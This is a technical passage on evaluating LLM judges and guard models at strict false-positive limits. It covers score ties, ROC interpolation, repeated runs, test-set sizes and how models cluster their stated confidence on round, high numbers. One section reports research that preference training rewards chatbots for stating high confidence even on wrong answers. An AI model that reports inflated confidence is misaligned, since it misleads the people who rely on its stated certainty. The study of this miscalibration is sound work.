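Plotting software usually joins the points of an ROC curve with straight lines. If it interpolates between (0, 0) and (3%, 60%), it will report 20% recall at 1% FPR, though every real threshold within that FPR limit gives zero recall. Muschelli warns that such lines give a "false impression" of the rates a score can reach, and prefers to draw steps.

There is one way to reach the line, which is to break ties at random. If the software flags each message in the top group with probability 1/3, it flags 1% of the harmless messages and 20% of the harmful ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general result: tossing a biased coin to choose between two decision rules yields any point on the line between them. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) writes this as a rule for scores with few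 values, such as those of a memory test. The rule flags everything above a critical value, nothing below it, and a random fraction of the cases exactly at it. To use up an FPR limit, the fraction should be

$$\rho = \frac{\text{limit} - \text{share of negatives above the value}}{\text{share of negatives at the value}}$$

which is (1% − 0)/3% = 1/3 in the example.

This makes sense for a team that can review only a third of the flagged messages and picks them at random. It's a poor solution for a guard model that blocks messages, because two users who send the same harmless message can get different treatment, and someone with a harmful request can try again. If each attempt has a 2/3 chance of getting through, at least one of two attempts gets through 89% of the time. An operator who doesn't plan to randomize should take the highest recall among the actual points on the curve with an FPR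 at or below the limit.

Sorting can hide the same mistake. Suppose a program sorts the messages by score and goes down the list until it has passed 1% of the harmless ones. The measured recall is about 20% if tied messages are in random order, but 60% if the sort keeps their original order and the file lists the harmful ones first. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that a common software library goes through predictions one at a time in this way, ignoring ties. In the paper's comparison of five scores, the choice between steps and lines alone moved sampled agreement from first place to last.

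The AUC depends on the same choice, because counting ties as half gives the area under the straight lines. Muschelli used a score with two values, and 50 of 85 positives and 32 of 84 negatives got the higher value. The AUC was 0.604 with half credit for ties and 0.364 with none. Several R packages, Python's scikit-learn and SAS all returned 0.604, while Stata returned either number depending on the command.

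### Recalibration and random noise

Recalibration can't separate tied scores, because it gives equal scores the same new value. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the logit of the score by a constant *T* and converts the result back into a probability. Like any strictly increasing formula, this keeps the scores in the same order, so it allows the same decisions as before. Sun and colleagues point out that a score with four distinct values still allows four thresholds after calibration.

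Ties caused by rounding are an apparent exception. The logit gaps of 6 and 10 both rounded to 1.00, but dividing them by 4 before computing the probabilities gives 0.82 and 0.92, which remain distinct after rounding. Sun and colleagues tested temperature scaling on GPT-4o mini, whose token-based scores were heavily saturated, using only thresholds on a fixed grid with steps of about 0.005. Before scaling, the system could handle 0–5% of cases automatically with at most 5% errors, depending on the dataset. After scaling, it could handle 63–75%. Scaling would have made no difference with exact thresholds on the unrounded scores. When a judge states its confidence in text, however, the text contains no unrounded score for an operator to use.

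Adding a small random number to each score splits ties, but the new order within a tied group is unrelated to which messages are harmful. On average, the result is the same straight line as choosing among the tied messages at random. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to stated confidence, the share of cases that the system could handle automatically stayed the same in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

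Asking the model for more decimals can also break ties, but it can make the ranking worse. Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals in six combinations, and the area under the precision–recall curve fell in all of them. In the worst case they report, GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580. A random score would have got more than 0.6, since its area is about equal to the share of positives. Noise in the last digits could not do that much damage, so the request must have changed more than those digits. To split a tie usefully, an operator needs a second measurement that depends on the message, such as a token-based score used only to order the messages in the top group.

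### What more runs can and cannot do

Sampled agreement over *k* runs gives *k* + 1 possible scores. The strictest useful threshold flags a message only if all *k* runs return "Unsafe". If a single run flags a particular harmless message with probability *p*, and runs are independent, all *k* runs flag it with probability *p*<sup>k</sup>. The FPR at this threshold is the average of *p*<sup>k</sup> over all harmless messages.

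For any message with *p* below 1, *p*<sup>k</sup> shrinks toward zero as *k* grows. For a message that every run flags, *p* = 1 and *p*<sup>k</sup> stays at 1. Therefore

$$\text{FPR}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right] \;\longrightarrow\; \Pr(p = 1) \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

and no number of runs can push the FPR below the share of harmless messages that the judge always flags, except by flagging nothing.

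In this invented example, a judge flags each message with a probability *p* that depends on the message. Among harmless messages, *p* is 0.02 for 94%, 0.6 for 4% and 1 for 2%. Among harmful messages, *p* is 0.1 for 20%, 0.8 for 30% and 1 for 50%.

| Runs, all of which must say "Unsafe" | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 2.86% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 2.31% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 2.02% | 53.2% |
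| 100 | 2.00% | 50.0% |

The first few runs remove most of the false alarms due to chance. Further runs cost the operator more money and reduce recall, while the FPR stays at 2%. Recall at 1% FPR is zero in every row.

With a real judge, few messages may have *p* exactly equal to 1, but a value close to 1 has much the same effect. If *p* = 0.9999, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs will all flag the message. A token-based score could distinguish this message from one with *p* = 0.99 in a single run.

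How fast the FPR falls depends on how many harmless messages have *p* near 1. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, worked out the mirror image of this problem. They consider a model that makes *k* attempts at each of many tasks, where the share of tasks still unsolved is the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* turns their result into one about false alarms. If the density of harmless messages near *p* = 1 behaves like *c*(1 − *p*)<sup>a−1</sup>, with *c* and *a* positive constants, then for large *k*

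$$\mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right] \approx c\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$$

where Γ(*a*) is another constant. In problem-solving, Meir and colleagues report, *a* is commonly below 1. If false alarms followed the same pattern with *a* = 0.5, cutting the FPR to a tenth would take a hundred times as many runs, even without a floor. Whether they do is an open question, since a judge's repeated false alarms need not behave like a model's repeated failures at mathematics or programming.

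Judges often give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. In a small pilot, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each. The verdict was the same all ten times for 80% of the prompts, so sampled agreement would have tied those prompts at the ends of the scale. (The temperature was 0, and a higher one would probably have produced more variation.) *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found less stable judges, with verdicts that flipped 13.6% of the time on average. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. But the majority of 50 runs only shows what the judge usually answers, which may be wrong.

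Repeated runs barely changed the number of false alarms from a guard model for online organizations that vote on spending proposals. *Mind the Gap* (2026) ran the guard one, three, five and seven times on 144 proposals and took the majority verdict. Three runs caught two borderline malicious proposals that a single run had missed, and more than three brought no further gain. The published rates imply that 44 of the proposals were malicious, and that the guard wrongly flagged about 16 of the other 100 with either one run or seven.

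Varying the prompt between runs does not remove the problem either. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested several models on multiple-choice questions, repeating each question eight times with the options in a different order. When a language model chose the same answer all eight times, that answer was wrong 17.8–21.5% of the time. For the decision model Jev, 36.7–37.9% of unanimous answers were wrong.

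Using different judges instead of one should help more, but different judges share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. The paper calculates that independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that highly accurate frontier models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even when the models came from different companies. Mixing frontier and open-weight judges gave the most independent information of the combinations tested.

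### Ties and confident errors

Recall at 1% FPR can be zero for two reasons. The score may have too few values at the top, so harmless and harmful messages share them, or the judge may give its highest scores to harmless messages. The second problem remains even when every message has a different score, because any threshold low enough to catch harmful messages also flags the harmless ones scored above them.

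An operator can often tell whether the problem is ties or poor ranking by listing the highest-scoring test messages. If they all have the same score and most are harmful, the problem is ties, and a finer score may solve it. If the scores differ and harmless messages come first, the operator needs a better judge, a clearer prompt or more information about each message. The floor on sampled agreement can come from either problem. A harmless message that every run flags may still have a slightly lower token probability than most harmful ones, and a token-based score would then separate them. If its token probability is higher, a token-based score would not help.

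A large tie also appears in the ROC curve as a jump, such as from (0, 0) to (3%, 60%). Chegini and colleagues' results show a different pattern for the reasoning classifier that caught none of XSTest's unsafe responses at 1% FPR. It caught 1.3% of them at 3% FPR and 2.6% at 5%, less than random scores would have caught at either limit. This suggests confident errors, although ties may have contributed. Even unrounded logits can tie, because much software computes them in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125.

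Some confident errors are mistakes in the test labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, reports that a notable portion of the model's false positives were prompts that arguably deserved a flag. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), on tasks with several raters, the human raters had been unanimous on only 10 of 72 sampled errors by Jev. On a set of medical conversations, though, physicians had been unanimous on 11 of 12 errors, so disputed labels can't explain all the errors.

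At strict thresholds, a few wrong labels can greatly reduce a judge's measured recall. Suppose 2% of the messages labelled harmless are actually harmful, and a perfect judge scores them just like the other harmful messages. To keep the measured FPR at 1%, the operator must set a threshold that leaves half of the mislabelled messages unflagged, along with about half of all the harmful ones, so the perfect judge's measured recall is about 50%.

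### A coarsening test

When a stated score does worse than a token-based one, an operator can check how much of the difference is due to ties. The test needs both scores for the same messages. It gives the token-based score the same ties as the stated one and measures how much recall this costs:

1. Count how many messages received each stated value.
2. Sort the messages by token-based score, without looking at the labels.
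3. Give the highest stated value to as many messages from the top of this list as originally received it, then the second-highest value to the next ones, and so on.
4. Compare recall at 1% FPR for the token-based score, its coarsened version and the stated score.

The coarsened score has the ranking of the token-based score and the ties of the stated one. The drop from the first recall to the second is the cost of ties. Any remaining difference between the second and the third comes from how the two scores rank messages across the groups. (Simply rounding each token-based score to the nearest stated value would be less informative. If the token-based scores are saturated, most of them would round to the top value and create a larger tie than the stated score has.)

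In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful messages, the stated score gives its top value to 30 harmless and 600 harmful ones. Flagging that group gives a 3% FPR, so the score's recall at 1% FPR is zero. The coarsened score ties the 630 messages with the highest token-based scores. Suppose the token-based score has a recall of 45% at 1% FPR, and 25 of those 630 messages are harmless. The lowest FPR at which the coarsened score can flag anything is then 2.5%, so its recall is also zero, and ties alone are enough to explain the failure. If only 8 of the 630 are harmless, the coarsened score catches 622 harmful messages, or 62%, and the original token-based score must catch at least as many. In that case, the stated score fails because it puts too many harmless messages in its top group.

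Chegini and colleagues compared the two scores on the same tasks but did not run this test. The scores ranked cases similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, but only stated confidence often had zero recall at 1% FPR. They attribute this to the small number of distinct values stated. That is plausible, but two scores can have a rank correlation of 0.8 across the whole list and still order the top few percent very differently.

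Merdjanovska and colleagues came closer to the test by reading the same stated number in two ways. A model that writes "95" also gives some probability to other digits in each position, and they averaged over the digits, weighted by these probabilities. For Qwen3-32B, this increased the number of distinct values per dataset from 8–12 to at least 630. On a set of film reviews, to get at least 98% accuracy on the accepted answers, an operator had to reject 39.7% of the model's answers using the written number and 28.1% using the weighted average. Some of this gain probably came from better ranking, since the two readings had an average rank correlation of 0.89. The accuracy target is also much less extreme than a 1% false positive rate.

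### How many harmless messages a test needs

Even a score with no ties and no confident errors needs enough test data. With 300 harmless test messages, a 1% FPR allows three false alarms, so the threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring harmless messages. If a threshold chosen in advance flags three of the 300, the 95% confidence interval for its true FPR runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

Choosing the threshold on the same 300 messages makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose the operator sets it just above the fourth-highest harmless score. The 300 scores divide the scale into 301 intervals, and the score of a new harmless message is equally likely to fall in any of them. Four of these intervals lie above the fourth-highest score, so the expected FPR is 4/301, or 1.3%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is about 65%.

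To show that the FPR is below a limit *f*, the simplest case is a test with no false alarms at all. If the true rate were *f*, then *n* harmless messages would all pass with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{f}$$

That means about 300 messages for a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Every false alarm in the test raises the number:

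| False alarms in the test | Harmless messages needed to show FPR below 1% | To show FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. They assume that the threshold was fixed before the test and that the test messages are independent and resemble those in deployment. A thousand small variations on ten prompts provide far less evidence than a thousand separate messages.

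Published tests are often much smaller. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.42% for its guard model, which is one false alarm among 238 harmless cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 2.3%, so the true rate could be more than five times as high. Running the judge ten times on each case would not narrow the interval much, because the 2,380 verdicts would still come from only 238 harmless cases.

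## Counts of the confidence values models state

How many answers tie at the same stated score depends on which numbers models write when asked how sure they are. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) counted these numbers for six models on three tests: 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 817 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The temperature was 0, and the prompt did not ask the model to reason about its confidence.

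Of the 101 numbers available, the models used between 15 and 28, and three numbers made up most of the replies:

| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Right at that value | Right overall | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
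| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of about 78%. About 22% of its answers were wrong, and about 14% were wrong with a confidence of 100, so roughly 65% of the wrong answers had the highest confidence. If an operator accepts every answer at or above some confidence threshold and counts each accepted wrong answer as a false positive, no threshold gives a false positive rate between zero and roughly 65%.

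Some of the published results are hard to reconcile. Dai and Wang report that Gemini's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.79, but a tie of that size limits it to about 0.6 when ties get half credit, even if the other 16 values rank the remaining answers perfectly. GPT-5.2's 78% accuracy on GSM8K is also surprisingly low, since GPT-4 had already reached 93.6% in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). The counts of values are easier to trust because they are simple to make and other studies found similar patterns.

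### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also changed the scale in the prompt to see whether this made the stated confidence more informative. They measured this with meta-d′, which comes from psychological research on how well people know when they are right. One picks a cutoff and calls every confidence above it high. With *H* for the share of right answers that have high confidence and *F* for the share of wrong answers that do,

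$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0. Dai and Wang stretched every scale to run from 0 to 1 and put the cutoff at 0.90 or 0.95.

They first varied the length of the scale, adding an older model, Llama-3-8B, for this comparison. Average meta-d′ was 1.34 on a scale of 0–5, 1.45 on 0–10, 1.59 on 0–20, 1.49 on 0–50 and 1.51 on 0–100. Every model had a higher meta-d′ on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, but the gain was often small. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 1.84 to 1.92. Answer accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

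These results don't show whether a strict threshold would work. If confidence followed bell curves with no ties, GPT-5.2's meta-d′ of 1.84 would imply 31% recall at 1% FPR, and 1.92 would imply 34%. But about a third of GPT-5.2's wrong answers had a confidence of exactly 95, so a threshold that accepts those answers has an FPR of at least about a third. Meta-d′ at a single cutoff doesn't show how many wrong answers scored above 95.

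Dai and Wang then kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom. Starting the scale at 20 made no significant difference. Starting at 40 lowered meta-d′ for every model, and starting at 60 lowered it further, to 1.38 for GPT-5.2. The models did not spread their replies over the new range. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered little more than one point, or 3.1% of the range.

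Part of this drop may come from the cutoff. A reply of 95 is above the 0.90 cutoff on a 0–100 scale, but on a 60–100 scale it is only 0.875 of the way up, so it counts as low confidence. A model that wrote the same numbers on both scales could therefore get a different meta-d′ on each. The comparison of scale lengths has a similar problem. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top value is above 0.90, while on the 0–100 scale ten values are.

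Models still favored multiples of five when the scale had irregular limits. About a fifth of the numbers on the scales 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79 are multiples of five, but they made up 69–83% of replies, down from 89–97% on the 0–100 scale. On a scale of 3–38, they made up 58–68% of replies, and 9–21% of replies were well outside the permitted range. Meta-d′ was lower on all these scales than on 0–100. Even changing the upper limit from 100 to 97 reduced it slightly for every model, which suggests that models treat 100 as a special value.

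### Why the numbers cluster

Models prefer multiples of five, and they prefer numbers near the top of the scale. These habits probably have different causes.

One explanation for the multiples of five is that models find the tokens for round numbers more likely, whatever the numbers are supposed to measure. The irregular ranges support this, since hardly anybody expresses confidence on a scale of 0–73. Dai and Wang also read the token probabilities of LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B when each model stated its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability, respectively. The clustering is therefore not just due to using a temperature of 0, at which a model always writes its most likely number. At a temperature of 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's replies on MMLU were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute the preference to how often these numbers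 occur in training text, but their experiments do not measure that.

Another explanation is that models imitate people. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found that four older models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100% on GSM8K, often in multiples of five, and compared this to how people express confidence in the text models learn from. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), 74% of 888,328 forecasts of political events made by people were multiples of five. The two explanations overlap, because if people write "95%" more often than "93%", the token for "95" will be more common in training text. A model in *CBEval* (2024) also preferred multiples of five when it graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and its most common grade was 65.

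Models can also copy confidence values that aren't round from their prompts. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) gave models sample answers with confidences such as 47%, 89% and 8%. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, copied these numbers so often that the researchers excluded every reply that repeated one.

Training on human preferences is a better-tested explanation for the preference for high numbers. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after training on human preferences. Their stated confidences on a 0–10 scale were fairly spread out before the training and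 mostly near the top afterwards. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of identical answers, one with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that people had rejected.

Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Chatbots trained with it were better calibrated and better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison before and after training because it changed the suspected cause and overconfidence fell. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar bias against hedged wording in a reward model, which gave plain statements an average reward of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human annotators also marked down hedging,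 but they did not favour emphatic certainty.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Rewards for high confidence could explain this, but they can't explain why stated values are often multiples of five, or why an essay grader gives 65 more often than any other number.

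### Would finer numbers carry information?

Even if a model used all 101 numbers, the extra detail might be noise. A rounding test can check this by merging neighbouring numbers that the model has already stated and measuring how much worse the forecasts become.

Friedman and colleagues ran this test on people, using forecasts from 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. They cut the probability scale into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. Brier scores became 31.4% worse on average with two bins, 11.8% worse with three, and only 1.9% worse with seven. For the best 2% of forecasters each year, whom the project called superforecasters, seven bins made scores 40.4% worse on average and 10.2% worse at the median.

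They also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding did no statistically detectable harm. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, far fewer than the 101 whole percentages. A larger sample might have revealed smaller losses, so the true number could be higher. After the researchers accounted for accuracy and practice, people who used fewer multiples of ten did not have forecasts that supported more bins, so using finer numbers was not in itself a sign of skill.

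Forecasts near certainty matter most for strict thresholds. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in the lowest and highest of seven bins, superforecasters' scores worsened by 85.8% on average. The percentage is large partly because these forecasts had very low Brier scores to begin with. Across all forecasters, scores worsened by 3.4% on average, though the median score improved slightly. Distinguishing 90% from 99% therefore made superforecasters' forecasts more accurate but made almost no difference for a typical participant.

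The same test on GPT-5.2's confidences would alter at most 5.8% of the replies, because the other 94.2% are already multiples of five. Rounding so few replies to the nearest five would hardly affect an average such as the AUC, but it could matter at 1% FPR. If replies of 98 or 99 were almost always right, they might be exactly the group an operator needs. Comparing recall at 1% FPR before and after rounding would test this. Rounding only removes thresholds, so recall on the same data cannot rise, and any fall measures how much recall the finer values added.

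Asking for a different scale is a different experiment, because the model writes new numbers and its stated confidence may change with the format. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found such a change. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that replies were even more concentrated on a 0–9 scale than on a 0–100 scale, but the 0–9 scale was about as useful for deciding which answers to reject. Sun and colleagues found that asking for three decimals made the ranking worse. Yang and colleagues tried 17 prompts on 11 models and found generally low resolution, because most models' scores were concentrated on few values. A prompt that combined a request for a probability, a longer explanation and five examples raised resolution slightly.

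### Ratings of other models' text

Most of this evidence concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, while a judge usually scores text that somebody else wrote. The most detailed count of judges' ratings is in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), which covers 64,000 ratings that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a scale of 1–100. Most ratings were between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers, and almost none were between 1 and 60.

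Stureborg and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4's ratings agreed with those of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.339 on a 1–5 scale, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. Averaging ten ratings on the 1–100 scale allows 991 different scores, but the correlation was still 0.379. On the 1–5 scale, averaging raised it to 0.397. More possible scores therefore improved agreement only when the scale was very coarse.

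*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a similar result from ELITR-Bench, a test of question answering about meetings. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, but comparison with human scores showed only three distinct levels of quality (ratings of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). If answers rated 9 are no better than those rated 6, raising the threshold from 6 to 9 selects fewer answers but not better ones.

Judges differ in where their ratings cluster. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10 and mostly gave scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that answers people preferred nearly always got high ratings, often above 8 out of 10. The answers they rejected got only slightly lower ratings, so ties were frequent.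 In *MAGIC* (2025), the scores Gemma 3 12B gave to essays clustered near the middle of the scale, although human graders used the full range.

Researchers also disagree on the best scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match with human ratings on a 0–5 scale, while Stureborg and colleagues got their best results with 1–10, and Dai and Wang with 0–20. The three studies used different tasks, models and measures, and an operator working at a 1% false positive rate can't assume any of these scales would be best at the top end of the score range.

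### From stated confidence to a harm score

Models prefer round numbers both when they state their confidence and when they rate other text, so a guard model asked for a probability of harm from 0 to 100 will probably use few values too. The crowding of stated confidence near 100 applies less directly to harm scores. A guard model that always states 95% confidence gives every message it labels safe a harm score of 0.05. These ties don't affect a strict threshold, but ties among harmless messages that the model labels unsafe with its highest confidence do.

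The share of harmless messages tied at the top score is the share that the guard model wrongly calls unsafe, multiplied by the fraction of those errors that receive the top confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave top confidence to 65% of its wrong answers to quiz questions, which can serve as a rough guide to the second number. A guard model that wrongly calls 5% of harmless messages unsafe would then give 3.3% of them the top score, which leaves no usable threshold at 1% FPR. If it gets only 1% wrong, the tie is 0.65%, so the top group is usable at 1% FPR but not at 0.1%. Meeting the 0.1% limit would require an error rate below about 0.15% on harmless messages. However, wrong answers to quiz questions may be a poor guide to false alarms. A quiz question often contains nothing that would reveal a misremembered fact, while a guard model can check its verdict against the whole message and might be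 less confident when it is wrong.

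## Comparisons in selective classification

Most comparisons of confidence scores come from selective classification, in which a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure such a system by its coverage and its selective risk:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases the system decides}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions}}{\text{cases the system decides}}$$

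A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk–coverage curve plots the two against each other for every threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe the ideal as a classifier with a "dial" for its error rate. They also point out that the score only has to rank the cases well and need not be a probability.

A perfect ranking would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. A model that is right on 81% of cases could then decide those cases without an error. Every further case it decided would be a mistake, so its accuracy at any higher coverage *c* would be 0.81/*c*. An operator who wants 95% accuracy could therefore automate at most 85% of cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this limit as a benchmark and measure how far real classifiers fall below it.

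For yes-or-no verdicts, the system usually accepts confident answers of both kinds. If *s* is the score for "unsafe", it accepts a case when

$$q = \max(s,\, 1-s)$$

reaches the threshold. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 both give *q* = 0.98, so the system blocks one message and passes the other without asking anyone. A guard model with a limit on false alarms works differently, because its threshold applies only to the upper end of *s*.

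### Seven scores on yes-or-no questions

Sun and colleagues compared seven ways to build a score, using nine models and three datasets. The questions were about a short passage (BoolQ), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), or biomedical research (PubMedQA). Two of the 27 model-dataset pairs produced too many unreadable replies, which left 25.

The simplest score was the model's stated confidence, converted into a probability of the positive answer. The other scores combined several model calls per case, usually ten. For some of these, the researchers wrote ten sub-questions for each dataset, such as whether two sentences share many words, and the model answered each with a number from 0 to 1. For others, the model answered ten paraphrases of the original question. The researchers combined each set of ten numbers in two ways, by a plain average and by logistic regression, which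 learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number. The last two scores were variants of the sub-question regression, one with temperature scaling and one with only the best three sub-questions.

Stated confidence ranked the cases well. On a version of the area under the precision–recall curve where a random score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, it averaged 0.80, with a range from 0.41 to 0.95. But it offered few thresholds. The median pair had only six levels of *q*, and at the median 58% of cases were on the most common level. GPT-4o mini had two levels on MNLI, so an operator could automate everything, the upper level or nothing. (A threshold on *s* itself could have up to twice as many levels, because 0.1 and 0.9 are different scores but give the same *q*.)

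Regression over ten sub-questions raised the median number of score levels to 228 and reduced the share of cases at the most common level to 3%. Each test set had at most 300 cases, so 228 levels is close to one per case. GPT-5 nano was the exception and gave nearly constant answers. Its score had only one level on every dataset, whether it was called once or ten times.

The extra levels rarely came with a better ranking. The sub-question regression had a larger area under the precision–recall curve than stated confidence in 4 of the 25 pairs, and the paraphrase regression did in 9. Many of the differences were also too small to be meaningful. In more than half of the pairs, the best multi-call score was within 0.01 of stated confidence, whose 95% confidence interval was 0.04 wide on average.

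The gains were mostly in weak models. With Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, paraphrases raised the area from 0.799 to 0.952. Strong models sometimes lost a lot. On PubMedQA, the sub-questions reduced GPT-4.1 mini's area from 0.953 to 0.667, about what a random score would get, although paraphrases gave 0.960. By area under the risk–coverage curve, stated confidence was better in 12 pairs and the calibrated sub-question score in 10. Making ten calls therefore gave an operator finer control over how many cases to automate, but did not reliably reduce errors.

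On MNLI, the plain average had an area of 0.462, below that of a random score, while regression reached 0.912. Sun and colleagues treated "does not follow" as the positive answer, so a high number on a sub-question about whether the second sentence follows is evidence for the negative answer. Averaging it with sub-questions where a high number supports the positive answer cancels the information. Regression avoided this by giving some sub-questions negative weights. Reversing those sub-questions by hand before averaging helped only partly. An operator who wants to combine several prompts without labelled data should at least make sure that a high number means the same thing in each.

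Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse every time, though it takes much less computation than making ten calls. The ranking worsened for Llama 3.1 70B as well as GPT-4o mini, with Llama's area on MNLI falling from 0.968 to 0.822. Models may also give coarse scores even when they are allowed to be more precise. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) let two models rate their own translations with any number from 0 to 1, and they used at most 11 values, all multiples of 0.1.

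### Why temperature scaling seemed to help

Only two of the nine models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, returned token probabilities. Their token-based scores ranked cases slightly better than stated confidence did, but the scores were saturated, with *q* above 0.99 in 65–94% of cases. This saturation explains why temperature scaling raised GPT-4o mini's coverage to 63–75% on the fixed grid of thresholds.

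The last two thresholds on that grid were at about 0.995 and 1. A score of 0.995 corresponds to a logit gap of 5.3, so no threshold on the grid could separate a case with a gap of 6 from one with a gap of 15. Dividing the gaps by a temperature of 5 gives a gap of 5.3 a score of 0.74 and a gap of 20 a score of 0.98. Nearly fifty of the grid's thresholds lie between those two scores. Exact thresholds would have separated the cases without scaling.

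Rabanser and Papernot note that temperature scaling can slightly change the order of cases when there are more than two possible answers. The top probability then depends on several gaps between logits. Suppose the top answer's logit is higher than the other two by 1 and 10 in one case, and by 2 and 2 in another. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, but at a temperature of 4 they become 0.54 and 0.45, which reverses the order. A judge that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has only one gap, so temperature scaling cannot reorder its cases. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against calibration by histogram binning, which creates new ties by replacing all the scores in a bin with one value.

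### Averaging over the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues broke ties in stated confidence by averaging over the digits the model could have written. They tested Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks with two to ten possible labels. One was SST-2, a set of 872 positive or negative sentences from film reviews. The model stated only eight different confidences there (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half the replies were 95.

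The formula for the digit average is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95". For the tens digit, it gives 80% probability to 9 and 20% to 8. For the units digit, it gives 70% to 5, 20% to 8 and 10% to 0. The tens contribute 88 and the units 5.1, so the score is 93.1. Another reply of "95" will usually have slightly different probabilities, which breaks the tie between the two cases.

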